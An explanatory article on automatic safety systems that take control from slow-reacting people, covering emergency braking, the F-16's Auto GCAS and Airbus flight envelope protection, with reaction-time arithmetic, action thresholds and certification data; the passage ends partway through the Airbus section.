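# Automatic systems that overrule people who react too slowly

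## Why a few seconds can decide who holds control

Automatic safety systems act to prevent harm without waiting for a person's order, and some take over when someone may be about to die. Automatic emergency braking, the most familiar example, slows a car when the driver has not reacted to something in the road. The F-16 fighter has a system that pulls the aircraft away from the ground when the pilot does not, and some warships can fire on incoming missiles without an operator's involvement.

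That seems at odds with the common expectation that people will keep checking machines longest where mistakes do the most harm. The expectation has some official support. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) explains that engineers who follow the principle of human-centred automation believe a human operator must keep the final say. A committee of the US National Research Council took a similar view of air traffic control, saying that computers could gather and analyse nearly everything but controllers should keep making the decisions. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to keep their vehicles under control in all circumstances. In medicine, *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 23 health professionals who wanted manual oversight of AI that helps allocate resources. These sources all favour human control, though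 none of them is a survey of the public.

Designers have given machines control in several deadly situations. They may have done so because the stakes were high and they wanted the most reliable performer, or because a person could not have acted before the harm happened. Emergencies usually combine high stakes with little time, so separating the two explanations requires looking at how much time there was and what another second would have changed.

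### From a warning to an action nobody can cancel

A warning leaves the action to a person, while an intervention is an action the system takes by itself. Human review means that a person examines the machine's decision and can stop it before it takes effect. Being able to cancel an intervention gives a person less control than review does, because by the time a driver cancels automatic braking, for example, the car is already slowing down. All three raise the question of who has authority, which is the power to decide what happens when the person and the machine would act differently.

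Sheridan and Verplank proposed a ten-step scale for this in 1978, and engineers still use it. Inagaki reproduces a simplified version, which runs roughly as follows.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person does the whole job |
| 2 | Lists every option |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation once the person approves |
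| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

A single level of automation rarely describes a whole machine, so Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, applied the scale separately to four jobs: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For example, the collision-avoidance system in airliners tracks other aircraft and works out an escape without help, then tells the pilots to climb or descend, but it isn't connected to the controls. The pilots should begin the manoeuvre within five seconds and may ignore the advice if they are certain it is wrong, so Inagaki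 puts the system at level 4.

The person keeps final authority up to level 5. At level 6, how much control the person has depends on how long they have to veto the system's action. Level 6 is close to human review if the operator has ten seconds, but it is effectively level 7 if they have only half a second.

The scale also leaves out whether the person can override the machine once it has acted. In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) illustrate the difference with a driver who starts to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming up from behind. Under soft protection, the steering wheel stiffens, but the driver can override the machine by pushing harder. Under hard protection, the machine ignores the steering input for a while, however hard the driver turns the wheel.

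A modern car can go through several of these steps in a single emergency if the driver doesn't react. According to Bundeswehr University Munich's *ADAS Automatic Emergency Brake System*, the usual sequence is a warning, then a brief touch of the brakes to get the driver's attention, then full braking. If the hazard appears too suddenly for a warning, the car goes straight to full braking. Transport Canada notes that the driver can still override the braking, for example by turning the wheel.

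### Why a warning loses its value

Inagaki and Sheridan use a small probability model to argue for moving beyond warnings. In the model, a car brakes hard and the driver behind does nothing. A warning prevents the crash only if the computer detects the danger, the computer detects that the driver is not braking, and the driver responds properly to the alarm. The chance of preventing the crash is the product of these three probabilities. Automatic braking removes the last factor because it does not depend on the driver's response. Suppose, for illustration, that the computer detects 95% of dangers and 99% of inactive drivers, and that drivers respond in time to 70% of warnings. Warnings then prevent about 66% of the crashes, and automatic braking prevents about 94%.

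The model favours automatic braking by assuming that it always prevents a crash once it starts. It also assumes that the computer's two judgements fail independently, though heavy rain on a shared sensor could make both fail together. But whatever the exact numbers, automatic braking prevents more crashes than warnings alone as long as some drivers miss some warnings.

A mistaken intervention can also do more harm than a mistaken warning. In the model the two are equally likely, because both happen when the computer misreads a safe road. False alarms annoy the driver, and enough of them will make the driver distrust the system, but a car that brakes hard for no reason may get hit from behind.

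Designers can reduce these errors by letting the computer wait and collect more information. That works well enough for automatic braking, up to a point, but the longer the computer waits, the less time the driver has to respond to a warning. A designer who wants few false alarms therefore ends up with warnings that come too late to use, which pushes the design towards automatic action even if nobody meant to take control from the driver.

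In simulator experiments that Inagaki and Sheridan describe, drivers accepted automatic braking well but did not fully accept being prevented from changing lanes, although this prevented more accidents than a warning did. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but are reluctant to let it stop them from doing what they want. The computer in those experiments never made a mistake, so the results cannot show how well drivers would accept such systems after a few false interventions.

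During an aircraft's takeoff run, the right holder of authority can change within seconds. If an engine fails, the pilot should stop if the aircraft is below a certain speed, called V1, and continue if it is above. The pilot has one or two seconds to notice and understand the alert, decide, and begin any stop. Inagaki analysed the expected losses and found that neither the pilot nor the computer should hold authority throughout. Authority belongs with the pilot far below V1 and with the computer almost at V1, if the pilot may hesitate. In between, it depends on circumstances. Showing "Go" or "Abort" instead of "Engine failure" helps the pilot, but in experiments better displays alone did not produce decisions as accurate as those made when authority shifted between pilot and computer. The right holder changes mostly because less time is left, though a wrong decision can also do more harm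 as the aircraft gets faster.

### Seventy metres at 100 km/h

A car at 100 km/h covers 27.8 metres every second. If it brakes at 8 m/s², a firm stop on a dry road, it needs v²/2a, or about 48 metres, to come to rest. Before braking, it travels at full speed until the driver or the system reacts. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds travels 42 metres before braking and stops after about 90 metres in total, while a system that reacts in 0.3 seconds travels 8 metres before braking and stops after about 57.

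If an obstacle is 70 metres ahead, the system stops the car with 13 metres to spare. The driver starts braking with only 28 metres left and hits the obstacle at about 64 km/h, when the car still has about 41% of its original kinetic energy.

The time budget is the time between the first detectable sign of danger and the last moment at which action still helps. If the goal is to avoid the collision altogether, the budget here is (70 − 48) / 27.8, or just under 0.8 seconds. Most human reactions take longer than that. The National Academies' *Diagnostic Assessment and Countermeasure Selection* (2024) gives a range of roughly 0.5 to 2.5 seconds for a driver to detect a hazard, identify it, decide what to do and begin to respond, and cites 2.5 seconds as the value for highway design.

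| Delay before braking | Distance to stop | Speed at 70 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s (idealised system) | 57 m | stopped |
| 0.5 s (fastest drivers) | 62 m | stopped |
| 1.17 s (typical system in track tests) | 81 m | 47 km/h |
| 1.5 s (driver in the example) | 90 m | 64 km/h |
| 1.8 s (system, then human approval) | 98 m | 77 km/h |
| 2.5 s (highway design value) | 118 m | 99 km/h |

The 0.3-second figure understates how long automatic braking takes. In *Brake Response Times of Advanced Emergency Braking Systems*, Taylor (2024) drove ten cars from model years 2019 to 2022 at a pedestrian dummy that moved out from behind a fence. The median time from the dummy coming into view to full braking was 1.17 seconds, with a range from 0.76 to 1.97, and in 12 of 207 runs the system did not brake at all. Those tests were at 32 and 48 km/h, so applying the median to 100 km/h gives only a rough estimate.

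The comparison also slightly understates the machine's advantage. Taylor stopped the clock at full braking, when the car had already lost some speed. The usual driver figure ends when the foot starts to press the pedal, and brakes take time to engage after that, as Visual Expert, a website on human perception, points out. People also have no single true reaction time. *A farewell to brake reaction times* (2016) describes drivers' evasive braking as a response to how quickly the obstacle grows in their view. With all this taken into account, the machine's advantage is smaller than the textbook example suggests. A typical car from Taylor's tests would still have hit the obstacle, but at 47 km/h instead of 64.

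As the table's row for human approval shows, a car that detects the obstacle in 0.3 seconds and then waits 1.5 seconds for the driver to agree takes longer to stop than one whose driver simply sees the obstacle and brakes. If the obstacle is 150 metres away, every car in the table stops in time, including the one that waits for approval. A collision at 100 km/h would be just as deadly in either case, so review is useless in this example because the shorter distance leaves too little time for it.

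### When acting is better than waiting

Speed is no help if the danger is not real. Let p be the probability that it is. Call the loss from a false intervention L_false, and call the loss that acting would avert L_miss. If the system acts, it risks a false intervention, at an expected loss of (1 − p) × L_false. If it holds back, the expected loss is p × L_miss. Acting is better when

p × L_miss > (1 − p) × L_false,

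which rearranges to

p > L_false / (L_false + L_miss).

Suppose braking unnecessarily causes a loss of 1 unit, for the jolt, and the collision it would prevent causes a loss of 1,000. The threshold is then 1/1,001, so the car should brake when the probability of a collision reaches about 0.1%. If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 50%. When a system can launch missiles in response to a reported attack, a false intervention would itself be a catastrophe. If L_false is 1,000,000 and L_miss is 10,000, the threshold is 99%.

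The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses, so multiplying both by a thousand leaves it unchanged. High stakes alone are therefore no reason to give a machine control or to withhold it. The choice depends on whether acting or holding back risks the larger loss. L_miss includes only the harm that acting would still prevent. As a system waits, p rises because the danger becomes more certain, but L_miss shrinks because less can still be saved, so the threshold rises too.

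Medicine has used this rule for half a century. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* traces it to a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer, and *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits the computer scientist Elkan with explaining the same fraction for machine classifiers. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* (Jacobs, Keter and colleagues, 2023), doctors may treat for malaria even when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but they want near certainty before giving chemotherapy.

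It is difficult to put values on the losses. Jacobs and colleagues had groups of postgraduate students, most of them doctors, list and weigh the harms of switching HIV patients to second-line drugs in a poor setting without reliable tests. One group's weights gave a threshold of 24%. Another's gave 46%, then 42% when the group weighed the harms again. The two groups had answered the same question by the same method, yet their thresholds differed by nearly a factor of two. An engineer who sets the threshold for a brake or a weapon has to make the same kind of judgement, usually once, for everybody who will use it.

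The probability p is easy to misjudge because it depends on how common real danger is. Suppose a detector catches 99% of real dangers and misfires in 0.1% of safe situations, and one situation in 10,000 is dangerous. When it triggers, the chance that the danger is real is only about 9%. The system should still intervene if its threshold for p is 0.1%, but not if it is 50%. So a system can be right to intervene even though it is usually mistaken, provided its mistakes do as little harm as its designers believe.

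Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, use the same factors to choose between a person and a machine: how often each misses a failure, how often each raises a false alarm, how serious the errors are and how likely a failure is. On that approach, an imperfect machine can still be the better choice, and being human is not enough reason to prefer a person.

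When there is time, a system can also pass the case to somebody else. Pollack and colleagues built a system that does this for deceased donors' kidneys. It recommends whether to keep offering a kidney down the waiting list or place it quickly out of turn so that it isn't wasted. They count a wasted kidney as twice as bad as needlessly bypassing the list, so by the rule above, the kidney should go out of turn when the risk of failing to place it early exceeds one in three. But the system settles a case only if its whole range of uncertainty about that risk lies on one side of the threshold. On past data, it settled 93.5% of cases and deferred the other 6.5%. A person could review the deferred cases in practice, but in the study a more complex model stood in for the reviewer.

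A kidney deteriorates over hours, which gives an expert time to review a doubtful case. When a car is 70 metres from an obstacle, its braking system can't wait for a person to decide, because waiting has the same effect as not braking. An engineer therefore has to decide in advance how the system will handle doubtful cases, by setting the threshold for braking.

### The harm that a good average can hide

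After people have used a system for a while, researchers judge it by comparing the risk of harm with what that risk would have been without the system. The risk ratio is the first risk divided by the second, so it is below 1 if the system reduces the risk and above 1 if it increases it.

Suppose a fleet of cars would have had 100 collisions. The system prevents 90 of them but causes 5 new ones, for example when a car brakes for a shadow and the one behind runs into it. Those 5 are induced harm. The fleet now has 15 collisions instead of 100, so the risk ratio is 0.15. That is a very good result, even though the 5 new collisions may have happened to people who were in no danger until the system acted.

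If nobody knows how many collisions the system causes, the ratio is (10 + x) / 100, where x is that number. At 40 induced collisions the ratio is 0.5, so the system still halves the total. At 90 it is 1, and the system has no overall effect on safety. Above 90 the system does harm overall, because it causes more collisions than the 90 it prevents.

Far fewer induced collisions are enough to outweigh the benefit if they are worse than the ones the system prevents. Suppose each of the original 100 collisions counts as 1 and each induced one counts as 20, perhaps because it happens at motorway speed. The 10 that remain and the 5 that the system causes then add up to 110, against 100 without the system, so the ratio is 1.1. Researchers who counted only collisions with whatever was in front of the car would miss this, because they would get a ratio of 0.10 whether the system had caused no crashes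 from behind, or five, or ninety.

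## The F-16 system that pulls up before the pilot can

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is software that takes control of a fighter aircraft about to hit the ground and flies it clear. The US Air Force began fielding it on the F-16 in autumn 2014, after nearly three decades of work by the Air Force Research Laboratory, NASA and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. It reached the F-35 in 2019. The system uses no machine learning (Hobbs and Li, 2023, *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*), and its inner workings are fully known.

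The system is designed to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot unintentionally flies a working aircraft into the ground. *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* (Doby, 2014) attributed 26% of F-16 losses and 75% of F-16 deaths to such accidents. One likely reason the share of deaths is higher is that a pilot whose engine fails can often eject, while a pilot who doesn't know he is about to crash has no reason to.

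### From terrain map to pull-up

The aircraft carries a digital map of ground heights and finds its position by GPS. The computer continually predicts the flight path from the aircraft's position, speed and attitude, and compares it with the terrain ahead. Thuloweit writes in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that when the predicted path touches the terrain, the autopilot abruptly rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 G, which makes the pilot feel five times as heavy as usual. Once the aircraft is clear of the ground, the autopilot returns control to the pilot.

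The important prediction is where the aircraft would go if the recovery started now. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 45 degrees and 400 knots, or 206 metres per second. If its speed stays constant, pulling out of a dive at angle γ with a force of n G costs a height of

h = (v²/g) × ln[(n − cos γ) / (n − 1)],

where v is the speed and g is 9.81 m/s². At 5 G that comes to about 306 metres. The aircraft is also losing 146 metres of height every second, so a one-second roll to get upright brings the total to about 450 metres. Leaving aside any safety margin, the recovery has to start at that height. A pilot who needs two seconds to notice the danger and react must start noticing it at about 740 metres. Between those two heights the pilot's time budget has already run out, but the machine still has time to act.

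Waiting until the last moment also keeps false interventions rare. An alert pilot practising a steep dive will normally pull out well above 450 metres, so if an aircraft is still diving at that height, its pilot is probably unaware of the danger or unable to respond. The system loses little by waiting, because an aircraft that just clears the ground avoids the crash entirely, while a car that brakes late may still hit something.

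Hobbs and Li confirm that the designers set the system to act later than a human pilot would. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) expresses this mathematically by requiring at least one control input to reach its maximum before the aircraft's closest approach to the ground. If none does, the aircraft could have manoeuvred harder, so the system could have waited longer.

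This works only because the F-16 can pull up so hard. At 2 G, the pull-out in the example would take about 1,100 metres instead of 306, and the system would have to step in while a competent pilot still had plenty of room.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes design requirements that let the pilot interrupt a recovery, switch the system off or select a level of protection. The system also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and when the aircraft is flying too slowly. The pilot therefore keeps authority throughout but cannot use it while unconscious, and the system does not need to detect whether the pilot is conscious.

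### Why warnings were not enough

Engineers tried warnings first. The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS introduction* credits these warnings with saving many lives, but they fail when the pilot is disoriented, distracted or unable to fly. An unconscious pilot may not hear the warning, a disoriented one may respond by pulling the wrong way, and one fixated on a target may not take it in.

As in cars, warnings that come early enough to use are often false alarms. In July 2024 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a study of ground collision avoidance for small aircraft, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki's *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (2024). It converts the standard for civil terrain warnings into the seconds a pilot has left to react. In cruise, an aircraft descending at 2,000 feet per minute must warn its pilot with at least 9 seconds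 left. At 250 feet per minute the minimum is 51 seconds, and the standard allows some warnings more than two minutes ahead. Many of these warnings sound during safe flight, and pilots often ignore them or turn them off.

The Air Force had a working automatic system by the early 1990s but halted the programme. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes how it was revived. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the accident data behind the decision and found that the earlier analysis "did not have denominators", meaning that it counted accidents without the hours flown. After adding the hours, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly to avoid the ground or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical failure. He also calculated that each dollar spent on the system would save the Air Force 65 dollars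 in aircraft.

People may have died because of the delay. In 2001 a test pilot, Major Aaron George, and a photographer, Judson Brohmer, died when their F-16 flew into the ground. George belonged to the squadron that later tested Auto GCAS, and its commander told Thuloweit that the system could have saved them.

Mapes's case combined the losses from the crashes with evidence that the pilots could not have prevented them in time. The losses alone cannot explain the change of mind, since crashes were just as deadly when the Air Force halted the programme. According to LeClair and colleagues, Air Force flight testers treat a planned dive as routine if the crew would have more than 8 seconds to react to a mistake, and as high risk if they would have less than 2.5 seconds. Below 1.5 seconds, the testers require a well-tested automatic recovery system. The categories have no statistical validation,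 as the researchers acknowledge, but they show that experienced pilots leave the last second and a half to an automatic system because no person can be relied on to react in that time.

### Three rules, in order of priority

The system has to meet three requirements, which Shapiro lists in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. The system must not make the aircraft lose controlled flight, exceed the limits of aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
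2. Do not interfere. It must let the pilot fly low, fight, attack ground targets and fly in close formation, and activate only when a collision requires it.
3. Prevent collisions.

Preventing collisions comes last, even though it is the system's purpose. This order makes sense when a false intervention could itself be deadly. A sudden 5 G pull in close formation could cause a mid-air collision, which might kill more people than the crash the system was meant to prevent. Under the threshold rule in the previous section, the system should therefore act only when a crash is very likely.

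Following the second rule also helps the system achieve the third, because pilots can switch the system off. In one study that Hobbs and Li cite, a pilot thought a single mistake would probably be enough to make pilots do so. Intervening a little earlier might save a few more aircraft if pilots left the system on, but it might save fewer in practice because some would switch it off.

### The dive over Arizona

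On 5 May 2016 a student pilot from an allied country was training over Arizona in an F-16, with his instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, flying nearby in another. The student went into a turn of more than 8 G, which drained the blood from his brain, and he passed out. Pilots usually get some warning as their field of view narrows, but the student, whose call sign is Ocho, told Thuloweit that he had none.

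The turn became a dive, and according to a reconstruction by Hobbs and colleagues, the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. O'Sullivan ordered the student to recover as the jet passed 12,500 feet, again at 11,000, and a third time, shouting, at 9,000. A recorded voice in the cockpit said "altitude" just above 11,000 feet and "pull up" at around 8,000. None of this brought the aircraft out of the dive. At about the time of the third radio call, Auto GCAS rolled the jet upright and pulled up, and it recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

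Ocho remembers waking to the word "recover", being confused for about a second, then seeing the ground and starting to pull. At 900 feet per second, the jet covered about 900 feet while he was confused. The system had already begun the recovery before he pulled, and according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, he then added to the pull. Because both contributed, calling this a save depends on a judgement about what the pilot could have done alone. O'Sullivan was sure that the student could not have woken in time.

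Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year* describes how the system saved two F-16 pilots in 2020. The pilots passed out at 15,800 and 17,000 feet, and the system engaged at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. Both woke during the pull-up and helped, but the Air Force Safety Center concluded that their own actions would have come too late.

### What the count of saves leaves out

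In November 2023, Hobbs and Li credited the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, the latest dated count. Lockheed Martin's page gives the same figures. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and the laboratory's news from after the July 2020 save lists 11 and 10. Each count differs from the next by one pilot and one aircraft, so the laboratory's count of 12 pilots probably predates the latest save.

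In 2016 the Air Force expected the system to save 10 lives over the F-16's remaining service life, according to Shapiro, but it saved more than that within a decade. The forecast may have been too cautious. Some of the rescued pilots might also have survived without help, although the Safety Center's review of the two Nevada cases makes that unlikely for those pilots. Pilots who pass out in a fast jet often survive. The Air Force reported eight such events in fiscal year 2020, across several types of aircraft, and nobody was hurt, even though the system activated in only two of them.

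The laboratory also reports that 75% of F-16 deaths come from controlled flight into terrain and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of those, which implies that it could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 deaths. But the laboratory gives the 98% as what the system can do, without comparing accident rates before and after 2014, and Doby forecast 90% when the system entered service.

F-16s have continued to crash for reasons that a pull-up cannot fix. One crashed in South Korea in 2023 after partly losing electrical power (Cohen, 2024, *Power outage downed US F-16 jet in 2023 crash in South Korea*). Another crashed in Michigan in September 2026 after a possible bird strike, and its pilot ejected (Greet, 2026, *F-16 Crashes in Northern Michigan, Pilot in Stable Condition After Ejecting*). Mid-air collisions have caused about 24% of F-16 losses, and Auto GCAS does not detect other aircraft.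 The laboratory has developed a combined system that does, but reported that the lack of a suitable data link between aircraft was holding it back.

These crashes do not contradict the laboratory's figures, because none of them was controlled flight into terrain. In 2018, a pilot in the Thunderbirds, the Air Force's display team, passed out during training and was killed. The system should prevent this kind of accident, but Popular Science does not report whether it was installed and active on his jet, so it is unclear whether his death contradicts the figures. Older F-16s did not have the system at the time, and the Air Force planned to start installing it on more than 300 of them in 2022.

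The larger gap concerns harm from the system itself. Neither the laboratory nor Lockheed Martin reports the saves alongside the hours flown since 2014 or the number of times the system has pulled up an aircraft that was in no danger. Without those numbers, nobody can calculate a risk ratio. Mapes found the same flaw, a lack of denominators, in the analysis that had stopped the programme.

False interventions seem to happen. LeClair's team, which included people who had tested Auto GCAS on the F-16 and F-35, accepts some unnecessary activations as normal in military use. The team also traces nearly all the serious faults that testers first found in the military versions to wrong, corrupted or missing terrain data. A map error can make the computer register a hill where there is none. Thuloweit adds that the test squadron was still working on fixes for problems found in the field, but does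 not describe them.

Before the system entered service, the laboratory's test programme recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure. This is strong evidence that the recovery works once it starts, but much weaker evidence of how often it would start unnecessarily in ordinary flying, because 103 flights is a small sample compared with the flights hundreds of aircraft make over a decade.

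The armed forces evidently find the record convincing. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will begin installing Auto GCAS on its Super Hornets and Growlers. In December 2026, Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported that Israel's defence ministry had signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to fit a system of this kind to its F-16s.

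### A version for small civil aircraft

Small private aircraft also fly into the ground, and ordinary automation does not reliably prevent it. In November 2026 a US safety committee warned that relying too much on the autopilot and getting out of practice at flying by hand can contribute to these accidents (Walsh, 2026, *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*).

LeClair and colleagues set out how the FAA could certify an automatic system for single-engine piston aircraft of up to 6,000 pounds. They connected NASA software to a commercial autopilot and autothrottle and tested it on 53 flights totaling 61.3 hours. The system avoided the terrain in re-creations of real accidents, but the team also found critical deficiencies in the software. The study is advice to the FAA, not FAA policy.

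It separates unnecessary activations that happen when the system is working as designed from those caused by an error, for example in the terrain data. Both are false interventions, but the errors worry the study more because they can steer a safe aircraft into danger. It proposes these limits:

| Failure | Proposed limit |
|---|---|
| Unnecessary activation while working as designed | 1 per 1,000 flight hours when cruising over mountains; 1 per 10 hours in continuous low flight there |
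| Erroneous activation that creates a risk of collision | 1 per 100,000 flight hours in cruise; 1 per 10,000 near airports |
| Failure to clear the terrain when the danger is real | 1 in 1,000 |

In its main argument, the study uses the last limit as the share of rescues that may fail. The number would also make sense as a limit on how often the equipment may be out of order. In one place the study expresses it as failures per flight hour, but one crash per 1,000 hours would be about a hundred times the fatal accident rate for US general aviation, which was 0.98 per 100,000 hours in 2019.

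By that argument, a rescue system can be allowed to fail more often than other equipment. Safety rules normally assume that the flight is going well and require that new equipment rarely cause a disaster. Auto GCAS acts when a disaster is already likely. If it fails in one rescue out of 1,000 and an average pilot in the same position would fail more often, using it saves lives, even though the usual rules would reject a device whose failures led to a crash that often. LeClair and colleagues apply this reasoning only to systems that can make an already catastrophic situation safe again, and they say explicitly that it does not apply to automated systems in general.

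It doesn't excuse harm the system causes either, because an erroneous activation can start from safe flight. The risk ratio in the study must therefore include three groups of collisions: those outside the system's reach, those it tries and fails to prevent, and those it causes. (The study's text inverts the ratio at one point, but its formula is right.) The study cites the 737 MAX, an airliner whose safety system caused accidents, to support counting the last group.

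Even so, how well the limit on induced danger protects people depends heavily on the pilot. A system that only just met the cruise limit would create a risk of collision once per 100,000 flight hours, about as often as general aviation now has a fatal accident of any kind. If pilots stopped 99 out of 100 of these collisions, the system would cause one crash per 10 million hours, and the lives it saved could easily outweigh that. If they stopped only half, it would cause one crash per 200,000 hours and could well do more harm than good.

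LeClair and colleagues expect pilots to respond correctly to an activation in daylight and clear weather, with good alerts and a button that disconnects the system. In cloud, pilots would first have to check other instruments to see whether the activation was a mistake. Cloud and darkness are also where pilots become disoriented and most need rescuing, so the design relies on their judgement when it is weakest.

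Part of the solution is to have the autopilot fly the escape at its normal rates, so that a mistaken command would move the aircraft slowly enough for the pilot to take over. But civil autopilots generally stay below 2 G, and an escape that gentle has to begin earlier. According to the study, activation with 4 to 10 seconds of reaction time left is acceptable for a disoriented civilian pilot. Earlier activation causes more false interventions, but the tests suggested there would be fewer if the system could turn away from high ground as well as climb over it.

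LeClair and colleagues think neither flight tests nor simulator tests are likely to be enough to establish the failure rates of such a complex system. The team flew for 61.3 hours, while one of the proposed limits allows a single dangerous error in 100,000. They therefore want large numbers of computer simulations with varied conditions. These can cover far more situations than test pilots can fly, but only the situations and faults that somebody has thought to include.

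Test pilots judged some activations unnecessary, and system errors caused others, yet all of them passed the existing standard for unwanted terrain warnings. A regulator using that standard would therefore not have counted any of them as false interventions.

Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) at the University of Tulsa then tested NASA's software more extensively in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*. They simulated over 60,000 situations in which an aircraft was heading for the ground, and the system prevented the collision in 98.5% of them. That is 15 failures per 1,000, compared with the 1 per 1,000 that LeClair and colleagues propose, though the measured rate depends on how difficult the simulated situations were.

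They also ran recorded tracks of more than 8,000 real flights, totaling over 3,000 hours, through the software to see when it would have taken control. It would have done so unnecessarily on more than 30% of the flights, especially around airports. That is at least 2,400 flights, or roughly 0.8 unnecessary activations per hour even if each flight had only one. The most lenient limit in LeClair's study is 0.1 per hour. Some activations occurred during practice landings and emergency training, when pilots approach the ground on purpose, and at least one was caused by an error in the recorded altitude. LeClair and colleagues had described the same NASA software as causing few unnecessary activations, based on 61 hours.

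Hook and colleagues recommend further tuning. The obvious remedy, which LeClair and colleagues also favour, is to suppress the system more aggressively near runways, but that would reduce its protection for a pilot about to hit a hill on the way to the runway.

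## Airbus flight envelope protection

The flight envelope protection on Airbus airliners limits how far the pilot's commands can take the aircraft, so it works throughout the flight, whereas Auto GCAS intervenes only when a crash is seconds away. It entered service on the A320 in 1988, and all later Airbus programmes have it as standard, according to Airbus' *Flight envelope protection* (2023).

The flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which an aircraft flies safely. Outside it, the wings may lose their lift or the structure may break. In older airliners, cables or hydraulic links connect the pilot's controls to the movable surfaces on the wings and tail. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot moves a sidestick, and computers work out how the surfaces should respond and send electrical signals to move them. Because every command passes through the computers, designers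 can program them to carry out only part of a command.

### The limits in numbers

In normal flight, pulling the sidestick back does not set the position of the elevators, the tail surfaces that raise and lower the nose. It requests a load factor, which is the force in G that presses the pilot into the seat, and the computers move the elevators to produce it. Moving the stick sideways requests a rate of roll. The A320's computers keep the result within these limits:

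| Quantity | Limit on the A320 |
|---|---|
| Bank | 67°; beyond 33°, the aircraft rolls back to 33° if the pilot lets go |
| Pitch | 30° nose up, less at low speed; 15° nose down |
| Load factor | +2.5 to −1 G with the flaps in; +2 to 0 G with them out |
| Angle of attack | Just short of the stall; the figure varies with weight and flap setting |
| Speed | Just above 350 knots or Mach 0.82 (82% of the speed of sound), the computers begin to raise the nose |

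The online guide *A320 Flight Controls (DSC-27)* also gives the bank and load-factor limits, which correspond closely. A level turn at bank angle φ requires 1/cos φ G. At the 67° bank limit that is 2.56 G, so a steeper level turn would exceed the load-factor limit.

The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air. Increasing it adds lift up to a critical point, beyond which the airflow breaks away and the wing stalls. Near that point, the sidestick starts to control the angle of attack instead of the load factor. The aircraft settles at a safe angle if the pilot lets go of the stick, and at the largest angle the computers allow if the pilot pulls it fully back. To leave this mode, the pilot has to push the stick forward, according to a passage from the A320 manual in *A320 Flight Controls*, a thread on a pilots' forum.

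Most of these limits only restrict what the pilot asks for. But the computers also intervene by raising the nose at high speed and setting the engines to full thrust if the angle of attack gets too large.

### How the protection drops away

Airbus uses the term "control law" for each set of rules the computers follow. FlyByWire Simulations' *Normal Law Protections in the A320*, written for a flight simulator, lists the failures that make the computers switch from one law to the next.

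| Law | When it applies | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Everything works, or one component has failed | All the limits |
| Alternate | Certain double or triple failures | Some load-factor protection; a stall warning instead of an angle-of-attack limit; no bank limit |
| Direct | Mainly after two or three inertial reference units fail | None; the stick moves the surfaces directly |
| Mechanical backup | No electrical power | None; the pilot has only the trim wheel and the rudder pedals |

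SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws* adds that the failure can be in a flight control computer, in a unit that supplies it with data, or in several systems at once, for example when both engines fail.

Limiting the angle of attack requires measuring it accurately, so the aircraft carries three sensors. If one disagrees with the other two, the computers reject it and stay in normal law. If they can no longer determine which readings are right, they switch to a law that depends less on those readings, and the pilot again becomes responsible for avoiding a stall.

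In June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France 447, an A330 over the Atlantic, and its controls dropped to alternate law, without normal law's stall protection. One of the pilots kept pulling back on the stick. The aircraft climbed, stalled and fell for more than three minutes, and all 228 people on board died. In normal law, with good angle-of-attack data, the same pull should not have stalled it. The unreliable airspeed readings that led to the loss of protection also made it harder for the pilots to understand what was happening.

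### Hard limits and soft limits

In normal law, Airbus's angle-of-attack limit is a hard limit, which the pilot can't exceed by pulling harder on the stick. Bernard Ziegler, a test pilot and engineer, championed this approach at Airbus. The argument for it is clearest when a pilot has to climb away from a mountain, because the steepest climb is close to the stall. Without protection, the pilot has to hold the aircraft just short of the stall, and it climbs less steeply if they pull too little or stalls if they pull too much. With a hard limit, the pilot can pull the stick fully back at once, and the computers find the right angle.

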